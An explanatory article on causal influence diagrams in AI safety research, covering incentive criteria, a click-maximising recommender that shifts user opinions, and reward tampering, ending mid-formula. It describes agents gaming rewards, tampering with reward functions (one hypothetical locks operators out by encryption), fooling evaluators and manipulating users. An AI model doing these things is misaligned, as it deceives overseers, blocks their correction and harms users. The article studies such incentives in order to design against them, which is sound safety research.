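# Causal influence diagrams in frontier AI developers' safety research and plans

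## What causal influence diagrams are and what it would mean for them to matter

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. For an AI system, it shows what the system decides, what it can observe beforehand, what its decision affects and which outcomes earn it reward. Since 2019, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have used these graphs to work out when a system would gain from unwanted behaviour, such as altering the process that produces its reward or changing a user's opinions to make the user easier to please. The work is mostly theory and needs no access to a trained model, so an analyst can draw the graph before anyone has built the system.

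Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, meet these problems in practice. One of them, Google DeepMind, employs some of the people who developed the diagrams. Judging whether the diagrams have affected how it or its rivals train and release models requires different evidence from judging whether the theory is sound.

### Reward, policy and human feedback

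Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something about its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, possibly involving chance, that it uses to choose actions based on its observations. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Many algorithms discount later rewards, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. Two runs of the same policy can turn out differently, so training aims for a high expected return, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. These definitions don't specify how the agent should collect its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the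 video game Pong, where an agent that plays for points has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, and to learn where that is.

Chatbots have no built-in score, so developers create one from people's judgements. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. Because the reward is a prediction of what raters will prefer, it can differ from what the developer wants. A wrong answer earns as much as a right one if raters find them equally convincing. Developers also use rewards that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests, but these don't fully capture what the developer wants either.

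### The parts of a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use the running example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Its diagram has four variables. Calorie intake is the decision, drawn as a rectangle. Fitness is the utility, which the system is meant to maximise, drawn as an octagon in 2019 and as a diamond in most later papers. Physical activity and the step count from a fitness tracker are chance variables, drawn as circles or rounded boxes. The system does not choose them, and they carry no reward in themselves.

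Four arrows connect these variables. Three of them represent causal effects. Physical activity affects both the step count and fitness, and calorie intake also affects fitness. The fourth arrow, a dotted one from the step count to calorie intake, means that the system sees the step count before it decides. Any arrow into a decision has this kind of meaning and is called an information link.

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. No arrow runs from physical activity to calorie intake, so the system cannot observe how active the user is and must rely on the tracker. Leaving out the arrow from calorie intake to physical activity means assuming that eating less will not make the user too tired to exercise. Someone who doubts that would add the arrow and might reach different conclusions. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a decision cannot depend on its own consequences.

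So far the diagram has no numbers. Adding them means listing the possible values of each variable and, for every variable except the decision, the probability of each value given the variables that point to it. The decision stays open until the agent supplies a policy π. The expected utility of the policy is then

V(π) = E[sum of the utility variables | π],

which corresponds to expected return in reinforcement learning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half the users are active, that the tracker classifies 80% of each group correctly, and that fitness counts as 1 when the advice suits the user and 0 when it does not. Always giving the same advice yields 0.5. Following the tracker yields 0.8, and no policy that sees only the step count can do better.

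A structural causal influence model extends the diagram so that it can be used to work out what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. In this model, a function determines each non-decision variable from the variables that point to it and a random term of its own, so all the randomness comes from these terms. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for a recommender system that chooses posts, where the posts affect both the user's opinion and the user's clicks. Once the system has a policy, the model becomes an ordinary causal model. It can then be used to work out, for example, how many clicks the usual posts would have received from this user if other posts had first shaped the user's opinion. Definitions of an agent's incentives are based on questions of this form.

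Reinforcement learning fits the same scheme. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw its smallest case with four nodes: the present state of the world, the agent's action, the next state and the reward. The agent observes the present state. That state and the action together cause the next state, which determines the reward. For a longer run, the analyst can repeat this pattern or treat the whole run as a single decision, the choice of a policy.

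### What separates a CID from its ancestors

An ordinary causal graph already has arrows for causes, which let it distinguish observing something from changing it. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give an example in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. A sprinkler is on 30% of the time, and the grass always turns green when it is on and turns green 30% of the time when it is off. Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59%. Someone who paints the grass green should leave it at 30%, because they have learned nothing about the sprinkler. Both calculations use the same probabilities, but they give different answers because the arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass, so changing the grass doesn't affect the sprinkler.

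In that graph the sprinkler follows a fixed rule. A CID adds a person, Mr Jones, who wants green grass and can see whether it is raining. The sprinkler becomes a decision, the grass becomes a utility, and the graph no longer contains a rule for when the sprinkler runs. The analyst derives that rule from Mr Jones's goal, and finds that he waters whenever it is dry. If he learned that his new lawn needed no water, his policy could change, whereas a fixed rule would stay the same. A CID is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the decision-maker chooses well in pursuit of the stated goal. Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is "almost always unrealistic", but defend it as the limit that more intelligent systems approach, and so as a clue to what a system is striving towards.

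Decision nodes and utility nodes come from decision analysis, the discipline of helping people choose under uncertainty. Analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, according to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, a note in the journal *Decision Analysis*. They were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and valuing the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected, and there were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. The diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to each other. The standard account is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams*, published in a 1984 collection and again in a journal in 2005. It recommends the diagrams both as input for computers and as pictures that people without technical training can follow.

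Arrows in those diagrams did not have to be causal. In 1994, Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* used a bet on a fair coin to show the problem this can cause. If the diagram contains only the bet and whether the bettor wins, it needs no arrow between them, because the chance of winning is one half either way. Yet the bet affects the result, since on any given toss one call wins and the other loses. Heckerman and Shachter called diagrams that avoid this fault "causal influence diagrams", a quarter of a century before DeepMind adopted the name. Their condition concerned only what decisions can affect, whereas DeepMind's stricter version requires every arrow between variables to be causal.

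*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version 2003) extended the older diagrams to several decision-makers with separate utilities. In one example, Alice considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree to improve her view of the sea, and Bob, who can see only that the tree is sick, decides whether to call a tree doctor. Koller and Milch wanted to represent and solve games more efficiently. In another example, many landowners build along a road and each sees only the nearest plots. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the equivalent game tree grows exponentially.

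All of this earlier work served someone who had a decision to make or a game to solve. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote, "Here, we invert the perspective." Their diagrams are for an observer who wants to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has optimised it for a given objective. The mathematics is largely the same, but the new use raises a question that decision analysts seldom had to ask, which is whether the system at the decision node behaves like a decision-maker at all.

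### Who took it up

Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023), presented the approach in a talk at Cambridge in January 2019. He published the paper that year with Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Legg and two colleagues then used the same notation to redraw other researchers' proposals for building safe AI, so that readers could compare the proposals and see their background assumptions.

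Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was discussing causal models with Everitt in the same year, as he recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). According to the institute, the two founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. The group has always been more a university network than a company team. The slides of a 2023 tutorial, Carey, Fox and Everitt's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, show thirteen members, two of whom, Everitt and Jon Richens, worked at Google DeepMind. A paper from the group is therefore not necessarily evidence of Google DeepMind's views, and even less so of its actions.

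The group has described both a modest and a more ambitious purpose for its work. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* describes the modest one, a precise common language for reasoning and communicating more clearly about how training shapes behaviour. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues also want to help designers avoid risky configurations and help regulators judge what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. The tutorial slides connect the two aims through a sequence of steps, from a real system to a causal model, then to the model's implications, and finally to improved training objectives. Carey's thesis stays near the start of that sequence. It offers definitions and theorems that might serve as specifications for future systems, and reports no experiments on AI systems. A common language could make reasoning and communication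 clearer without changing any training run, so success at the modest aim is not evidence of success at the larger one.

### Five degrees of influence

Influence on a developer comes in degrees, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Degree | What happens at the developer | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A paper, plan or model report cites the work | The reference itself |
| Problem statement | Staff use a diagram, or a concept defined with one, to say what could go wrong | A passage whose argument relies on the diagram or concept |
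| Experiment or method | The analysis shapes what researchers test or how a training method works | A traceable step from the diagram to the design |
| Released model | The developer uses the method on a model that it releases | A technical report or company statement that names both method and model |
| Changed decision | Without the analysis, the developer would have trained or released the model differently | A record of the alternative and of the reason for dropping it |

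Citations are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that causal influence diagrams matter to a paper, since authors also cite work out of courtesy or for background. A diagram in a problem statement matters if removing the graph and its vocabulary would also remove part of the argument; otherwise, it is only an illustration.

A diagram contributes to the design of an experiment or method if it came first and predicted which version of a system would misbehave. A diagram drawn afterwards is still useful for explaining the result, and the group's own history contains clear cases of this. Researchers had devised several remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the source of its reward, without any formal causal analysis. Everitt and colleagues later showed that all of these remedies work by cutting particular causal links.

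Only a document about a released model can show that the method was used on that model. An experiment in a toy environment is not enough, even if the developer's own staff ran it, and neither is a research plan that lists the method as promising. A developer can also use a method without citing its origin, so the method may have been used on a released model even if the citation is missing.

It is hardest to establish that the diagrams changed a decision, because that depends on what the developer would have done without them. Worries about agents that seize control of their reward or resist being switched off predate the 2019 papers, which cite a decade of work on them, so a developer that guards against reward tampering might have done so anyway. Showing otherwise would take something like an earlier training plan, a memo that gives the diagram analysis as the reason for abandoning it,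 or consistent testimony from the people who made the decision.

Outsiders rarely see material of that kind. They have only the research papers, blog posts, safety frameworks and model cards that companies choose to publish. These can confirm that a developer used a method, but they can seldom rule it out. For example, a researcher at Google DeepMind could change a colleague's training run through a conversation that is never cited. A method's absence from a model card is stronger evidence against its use when the card describes the training in detail. A card that covers training in one paragraph would probably leave the method out even if it had been used.

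## How an incentive is read off a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable in a diagram can have. Value of information means the agent would do better if it saw the variable before deciding. A response incentive means the agent's best decision depends on the variable. Value of control means the agent would do better if it could set the variable directly. An instrumental control incentive means the agent's decision affects its utility through the variable. Working out any of these exactly requires a model with numbers, but each also has a graphical criterion, a test that uses only the arrows, so a designer can apply it before the probabilities are known.

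In the formulas below, D is the agent's only decision, U is its total utility and X is the variable in question. U(x) is the utility that would result if something outside the model set X to x, and X(d) is the value X would take if the decision were d. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, and any variable that a directed path from D reaches is downstream of the decision.

### Value of information

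To find the value of information of X, the analyst compares two versions of the same model, one with an information link from X to D and one without. X has value of information if

max E[U] with the link > max E[U] without it,

where each maximum is over all policies. Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 for guessing a fair coin toss and 0 for getting it wrong. Guessing blind yields 0.5 on average and looking first yields 1, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5. In the calorie example, with its invented numbers, the step count is worth 0.3, because it raises expected fitness from 0.5 to 0.8. Physical activity, which the system cannot see, would be worth another 0.2. The question makes sense only for variables that are not downstream of the decision, since otherwise the new link would close a loop.

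The graphical criterion depends on whether X can carry information about the utility beyond what the agent already knows. The rules for determining this are called d-separation. A chain A → B → C carries information between A and C until someone observes B, and so does a fork A ← B → C. A collider, A → B ← C, carries no information between A and C until someone observes B or one of its effects. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm. Learning of an earthquake normally doesn't change the probability of a burglar, but if the alarm is ringing, it makes a burglar less likely.

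A graph admits value of information for X if and only if, given the decision D and the agent's other observations, an information-carrying path connects X to a utility node downstream of D. Everitt and colleagues describe how to check this by hand in their 2019 paper. The analyst marks the decision and every observation other than X, then tries to walk to X from a utility node that the decision affects. The walk begins backwards, against the arrows, and may switch to forwards at any unmarked node. It cannot pass through a marked node, but if it reaches one while going forwards, it may switch to going backwards there.

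In one example, the test is applied to a calorie recommender that sees a step count and also receives an estimate of walking distance, computed from the step count alone. The walk starts at fitness, goes back to physical activity and then forward to the step count. Because the step count is marked, the walk has to turn back there and never reaches the distance estimate. Even an accurate estimate is therefore useless to a system that already sees the step count.

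### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if changing X would sometimes change the decision D. Formally, D(x), the decision when X is set to x, must differ from D for some value x and some setting of the model's random terms. The policy stays fixed while X changes, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In their version of the sprinkler example, Mr Jones sees a weather forecast instead of the rain. His decision responds to the forecast, and also to the weather if the forecast tracks it. It does not respond to whether the newspaper arrived that morning, although he can see that too.

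The graphical criterion has two steps because an agent may observe things, such as the newspaper, that don't help it decide. The analyst first deletes the information links from all observations that fail the test for value of information, which leaves the minimal reduction of the graph. The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision D. Without the first step, every observation would appear to influence the agent's decision.

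*Agent Incentives* illustrates the criterion with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these, so the analyst prunes the link from gender to the prediction as useless. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the predictor can have an incentive to respond to race even though race is not one of its inputs.

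This matters for counterfactual fairness, which a prediction violates if changing an applicant's race or gender would change the prediction. Under an older criterion, such unfairness is possible here for both race and gender, because both lie upstream of the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive, and here only race does. Their remedy is to withhold the applicant's high school from the predictor.

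The same example shows how response incentives differ from value of information. When the predictor has the high school as an input, adding race would not improve its prediction of the grade, so race has no value of information, though it does have a response incentive. If the university withholds the high school, knowing race would improve the prediction but the predictor has no way to use it, so race has value of information without a response incentive.

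In safety work, a response incentive is often desirable because a system should react to its shutdown button. The criterion can show only that a reaction is possible, not that the system will react by shutting down.

### Value of control

X has value of control if the agent would do better by choosing how X behaves as well as choosing its own policy:

max E[U] < max E[U(g)],

where the maximum on the right is over policies and over every rule g that could replace the one now governing X, using the same inputs. In the coin game the value of control is 0.5, because a player who can fix the coin at heads always wins.

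A graph admits value of control for X if and only if a directed path runs from X to a utility node after the same pruning as before. The path can go through the decision itself, so control in this sense includes improving one's own information. In the calorie example, the step count affects fitness only through the advice, but it still has value of control because replacing the tracker's faulty rule with an accurate one would raise expected fitness from 0.8 to 1.

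The 2019 paper treated value of information and value of control as the agent's incentives, and called them observation incentives and intervention incentives. Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that this overstates what drives an agent's policy. Under those definitions, a chess program has an intervention incentive on its opponent resigning at once, although nothing it does may be able to bring that about. They proposed response incentives and control incentives instead, which take the agent's abilities into account.

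### Instrumental control incentives

The definition has to separate the agent's effect on X from everything else its decision does. It uses the quantity U(X(d)), the utility the agent would get if its actual decision stayed in place but X took the value it would have had under another decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

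where o stands for what the agent observes. The 2021 definition leaves open which d it means. The 2020 version is explicit that the inequality must hold for some alternative decision and some observations that can actually occur.

Everitt and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

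The graphical criterion is the simplest of the four. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node U, D → … → X → … → U. Such a path means that the agent can influence X and that X can affect the agent's reward. X may be the utility node itself. No pruning is needed, because a path that leaves D cannot return to D in a graph without loops.

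### The content recommender, with numbers

The paper's main safety example is the recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Its full diagram adds the user's original opinions and the recommender's model of them, which it uses when choosing posts. The original opinions and the posts determine the user's influenced opinions, which together with the posts determine clicks. The four criteria give the following results for this graph, where "yes" means the graph admits the property.

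| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| System's model of them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Not defined | Not defined | Yes | Yes |

The system would benefit from choosing what its users believed before they arrived, but it can change their beliefs only after they arrive.

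To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose the user starts out moderate and the system chooses between two posts. The neutral post leaves the user moderate and earns 5 clicks. The provocative post makes the user extreme with probability 0.6, in which case it earns 10 clicks. Otherwise the user stays moderate and the post earns 4. The provocative post therefore earns an expected 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 clicks, so the optimal policy is to show it.

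To test for an instrumental control incentive on opinion, we keep the provocative post but give the user the moderate opinion that the neutral post would have produced. The provocative post then gets 4 clicks instead of 7.6, so there is an incentive. For a user whose opinion is moderate, the provocative post gets 1 click fewer than the neutral one. The system chooses it only because its effect on opinion adds an expected 3.6 clicks.

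Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The diagram then no longer has a path from the posts through the influenced opinions to the reward. With the same numbers, the neutral post scores 5 and the provocative post scores 4, so the system chooses the neutral post. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to choose posts that the user likes. Later work calls this kind of reward a path-specific objective.

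The redesign depends on the prediction being right. A model trained on ordinary browsing data would pick up the effects of earlier posts on opinion and bring the incentive back. The paper suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone. Carey later restated the reward as the clicks the user would give after seeing posts that change no opinions. He acknowledges that nobody can observe this quantity, because real users click according to the opinions they actually have. Estimating it requires further assumptions, such as that opinions change slowly enough to be inferred from a long record of clicks.

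### Soundness and completeness

A graphical criterion is sound if every incentive it rules out is absent from every model with that graph, whatever the model's numerical details. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. So if a complete criterion does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. *Agent Incentives* proves that all four criteria are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision.

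A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node U. If no directed path runs from D to X, the decision cannot change X, so X(d), the value X would take under decision d, equals X. If none runs from X to a utility node, changing X cannot change the utility. In both cases U(X(d)) = U, so there is no incentive. To prove completeness, that every graph with such a path admits the incentive, let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path equal the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0, so this model has the incentive.

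The proof for response incentives takes more work. To show soundness, we start with any optimal policy and change it so that it ignores the useless observations, always acting as if they had one fixed set of values. D-separation guarantees that this does not lower expected utility, so the new policy is also optimal. It can respond only to variables that still have a path to D after pruning. If X has no such path, at least one optimal policy ignores it, so X has no response incentive.

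The proof of completeness builds a puzzle on the graph. The agent guesses the side of a hidden coin, whose sides count as 1 and −1, and it earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. One observation, which depends on X, reveals the first coin in a series that ends with the hidden one. The other observations reveal only whether neighbouring coins match. The agent can work out the hidden coin by multiplying all its observations together, so an optimal policy always earns 1. If something outside the model sets X to 0, the agent can no longer observe the first coin. Its decisions then carry no information about the hidden coin and earn 0 on average. Every optimal policy must therefore decide differently in some cases when X changes.

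The same construction proves completeness for value of information, for which earlier researchers had shown only soundness. An attempted proof from 1999 relied on X and the utility being statistically dependent, which isn't enough because a variable can be informative about the utility without helping the agent choose better.

Completeness guarantees only that some model with the graph has the incentive, so the system under study may not have it. In one variation on the invented recommender, opinion makes no difference to clicks, and the neutral post always gets 5 clicks while the provocative post always gets 4. The diagram is the same as the original, including the path through opinion, but there is no incentive.

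In the second variation, extreme users lose interest in the site. The neutral post earns 5 from a moderate user and 1 from an extreme one, while the provocative post earns 4 and 1. The neutral post is now optimal. If the user had the opinion that the provocative post tends to produce, the neutral post would earn only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. Opinion therefore has an instrumental control incentive, and the system acts on it by leaving the user moderate. The definition requires only that the agent's influence on X affects its utility, so the incentive can exist even when the agent does best by leaving X alone.

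If the graph is right and contains no path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If there is a path, the incentive is possible, but the designer needs numbers or an experiment to find out whether it exists and, if so, its strength and direction.

### Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

Removing an instrumental control incentive does not stop a system from changing the variable. In the redesigned recommender, an arrow still runs from the posts to the influenced opinions. Suppose a moderate user likes the provocative post better, so that the predicted scores are 6 for the provocative post and 5 for the neutral one. The system shows the provocative post, and 60% of such users become extreme, even though the system gains nothing from their change of opinion.

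Carey added a fifth concept, the impact incentive, which is present when every optimal policy moves a variable X more than a set distance from where a chosen baseline policy would have left it. The graph admits an impact incentive when both X and a utility node are downstream of the decision, whether or not any path to the utility runs through X. One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for moving X away from its baseline. Carey points out that this creates a new instrumental control incentive on X, because the system now gets more reward by keeping X near its baseline.

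Gorman raises a more serious objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post written with Stuart Armstrong. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players to sell expensive weapons. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. A newcomer who loses to an opponent with a mace overrates maces and wants to buy one. The analogous redesign rewards the system for what the player would have spent had they kept their original ranking of the weapons, with everything else unchanged.

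This can fail because "everything else" includes the player's skill, and watching a skilled opponent use a mace also teaches a newcomer how to fight with one. The changed ranking and the new skill always appear together in the system's data, so the data fit two explanations equally well. Players may buy maces because they overrate them, or because they have learned to use them. If the system learns the second explanation, it will predict that the player buys a mace even with the original ranking, and it will keep choosing opponents with maces even though the path has been removed from the diagram.

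One of the researchers behind the redesign replied in the comments that lacking a control incentive does not make a variable safe from influence. The group had by then added the word "instrumental" to the term, to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. The post's side answered that the danger is greater than a side effect, since the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The theorem holds despite this objection, because it concerns optimal policies for the reward as defined, whereas the game's system has learned a wrong estimate of that reward. A designer who relies on the theorem still has to make sure that the training data is enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

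### What the analyst has to assume

All four criteria assume the graph is correct, but observing how a system behaves may not be enough to check that. Everitt and colleagues compare a diagram in which D affects X and X affects U with another in which D affects X and U separately. The two can produce identical statistics under every policy the agent might follow, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on X. Telling them apart requires changing X independently of the decision or knowing how the system works. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers often do know, because they choose what the agent observes and what it is rewarded for, and many of the arrows follow from those choices. That argument is weaker for arrows that represent effects on users' thinking, such as the one from posts to opinions.

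The definitions also assume an optimal policy and require every optimal policy to have the property. If two policies tie for the best score and only one responds to race, there is no response incentive on race, although a trained system might well end up with the one that responds. The theorems do not settle whether trained models pursue their reward closely enough for any of this to apply, which is an empirical question. The graph also cannot rank incentives by strength or easily represent causal relationships that change over time.

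The last assumption is that the agent makes only one decision. Everitt and colleagues consider this adequate for supervised learning, for problems in which each choice is independent of the others, and for reinforcement learning if choosing a whole policy is treated as the one decision.

### Several decisions and several agents

Treating a whole policy as one decision works for a single agent. A comment under Gorman's post gives an example in which a system picks five posts in advance and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. A post about cats gets a click half the time. A first post about pandas gets a click 40% of the time, but users who click come to love pandas and click on every panda post that follows. Five cat posts earn about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts earn 2, so a system rewarded for clicks chooses pandas. If the reward instead assumes that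 the user's original opinions persist, the panda posts earn only about 0.66, and the system chooses cats. This analysis clearly shows the incentive on opinion, but Everitt and colleagues note that it loses some detail because it assigns the incentive to the whole plan rather than to a particular decision.

The alternative is to analyse one decision at a time and hold the policies behind all the others fixed. This method can also be applied to several agents, but in practice agents adapt their policies. An adversary who knows that the agent has gained information may become more cautious, leaving the agent worse off than it was without the information. With only one decision-maker, extra information can't do harm, since the agent could ignore it.

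Everitt and colleagues also describe a common reinforcement learning design for which the single-decision test gives a misleading answer. In an actor-critic system, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to that score, so by the criterion the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to predict the reward that actions lead to, and the reward depends on the state, so the actor ends up choosing actions as if it were trying to control the state. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the single-decision test is safe when no other part of the system adapts to the change the analyst imagines.

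According to Carey, a complete criterion for value of information exists for all "soluble" diagrams with a single agent and several decisions. In these diagrams, the agent may forget between decisions only what would no longer help it choose, so the problem can be solved by working backwards from the last decision. A diagram is not soluble if two decisions each contain information useful to the other and neither can observe the other. Carey's thesis extends the proofs to many of these insoluble diagrams but does not reach a complete criterion.

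Researchers outside the developers continue to work on richer models. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) build on structural causal influence models to represent repeated decisions, limits on the agent's choices, and memory. They aim to simulate economies and computing systems, and their results concern how to assemble such models from parts and solve them efficiently. They cover one agent and leave several agents to future work. Structural causal games, a separate line of research, already represent several agents with causal arrows. Everitt and colleagues still list incentive definitions and graphical criteria for several decisions and several agents as future work.

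## Reward tampering analysed with diagrams

Everitt and Hutter (2019) used causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to work out which designs make it worthwhile for an agent to tamper with the source of its reward. They represented each form of tampering as a path from an action to the reward, and each remedy as a change that removes the path. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined them for the version published under the same title in the journal *Synthese* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021).

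A designer could instead encrypt the reward function or keep it on a separate machine. Everitt and Hutter expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences, so they look for designs under which the agent would gain nothing from tampering.

### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

Reward hacking can occur without tampering. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent went round in a small circle hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. It exploited scoring rules that described winning poorly, without changing them. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming.

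In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns events into reward. In a hypothetical example, a program that administers a computer system finds that one variable in memory tracks its own reward. It sets the variable far above its normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the rule unchanged but feeds it false information. In a real case, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead positioned itself so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be holding the object.

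The 2019 version lists a third kind of reward tampering, tampering with the feedback that trains a reward function, while the 2021 abstract names only two. An agent that corrupts the feedback also changes the function learned from it, so feedback tampering can count as an indirect form of reward function tampering.

To draw these problems, the analyst splits the world into parts. Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the ordinary state of the world afterwards, Θ₂ the settings of the reward function at that time, and R₂ the reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

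A₁ → S₂ → R₂
A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The agent can earn reward along the upper path by changing the world, as the designer intended, or along the lower path by changing how the world is scored. In input tampering, the unwanted path is A₁ → C₂ → O₂ → R₂, where C₂ is the condition of the sensors and O₂ is what the reward function observes.

For agents that act repeatedly, the path test for an instrumental control incentive needs one more condition. The path from the variable to the reward must not pass through another of the agent's actions. If every such path passes through one, the agent can gain from changing the variable only by becoming better informed. Everitt and Hutter call an incentive that meets both conditions a tampering incentive. They argue for their results from the diagrams and present them as numbered claims rather than new theorems.

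### Earlier work on wireheading

The older name for much of reward tampering is wireheading, after experiments in 1954 in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through an electrode and kept pressing the button instead of eating. In an early remedy from 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed agents that could rewrite all their own code but evaluated any rewrite using the reward function they already had. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box" with which an agent could control everything it observed. The next year Bill Hibbard proposed basing rewards on an agent's model of the world instead of on its observations.

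Everitt had also worked on the problem without influence diagrams. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 paper of his, with Filan, Daswani and Hutter, on agents that can modify themselves. Self-modification is harmless if the agent judges possible futures by its present utility function, but dangerous if it judges them by the utility function it will have by then. An agent that doesn't foresee the effects of self-modification may modify itself out of indifference. In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and others studied corrupted rewards, and found cases in which no amount of data lets an agent recover the true reward.

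### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The drawing shows one diamond and three rocks. At every time step the reward is

R = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area.

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so Θ(diamond) starts at 1 and Θ(rock) at −1. Each setting has its own square on the grid, and stepping on it switches the setting between 1 and −1.

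To see how this affects the agent's plans, suppose a run lasts 20 steps and the goal area has room for everything (the timings are invented). An honest agent delivers the diamond at step 5 and leaves the rocks alone. It earns 1 point per step from step 5 through step 20, for a total of 16.

The other plan starts with a detour to the rock square, which sets Θ(rock) to 1. The agent then delivers the diamond at step 8 and the rocks at steps 11, 14 and 17. The deliveries earn 13, 10, 7 and 4 points, a total of 34. Under the user's original settings, the same deliveries are worth 13 − 10 − 7 − 4 = −8.

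The agent has to change the setting first because every rock delivered earlier would reduce its reward by one point per step. The detour also delays the diamond, so the agent gives up some early reward to get more later. With these timings, the two plans yield the same total reward over 13 steps, and tampering yields more in any longer run.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter for a wider audience, uses a variant in which the agent can push a word that determines which objects earn reward. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns the most reward by pushing the word and then collecting rocks instead of diamonds.

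### Judging plans by the current reward function

An ordinary planning agent predicts each plan's outcome and adds up the rewards it would receive. It scores the state at a future time k with the settings in force then, R(S_k; Θ_k). Under Schmidhuber's remedy, which Everitt and Hutter call current-RF optimisation (RF for reward function), an agent deciding at time t scores every future state with the present settings, R(S_k; Θ_t). In the example, this agent values the honest plan at 16 and the tampering plan at −8, so it delivers the diamond.

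In the diagram, an arrow from Θ₁ to R₂ replaces the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂. The agent would still score higher if Θ₁ assigned higher rewards, but Θ₁ was fixed before the agent's first action, so no path leads from its actions to Θ₁.

The agent needs what Everitt and Hutter call query access, the ability to check how the reward function would score a state that has not occurred. Many planning agents instead learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received, which looks similar but is not safe. If such an agent crosses the rock square a few times, it learns that crossing it makes rocks valuable, and its predictions then favour tampering.

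Even if an agent judges outcomes by its present reward function, a change to that function's settings during a run will make it start working towards a different goal, and it may undo what it has already done. Everitt and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player with its own objective, and consider two ways for the present player to deal with the later ones.

An agent that is aware of this inconsistency works backwards from the end of the run and predicts what its later selves will do with whatever settings they have. That creates a new path,

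A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃,

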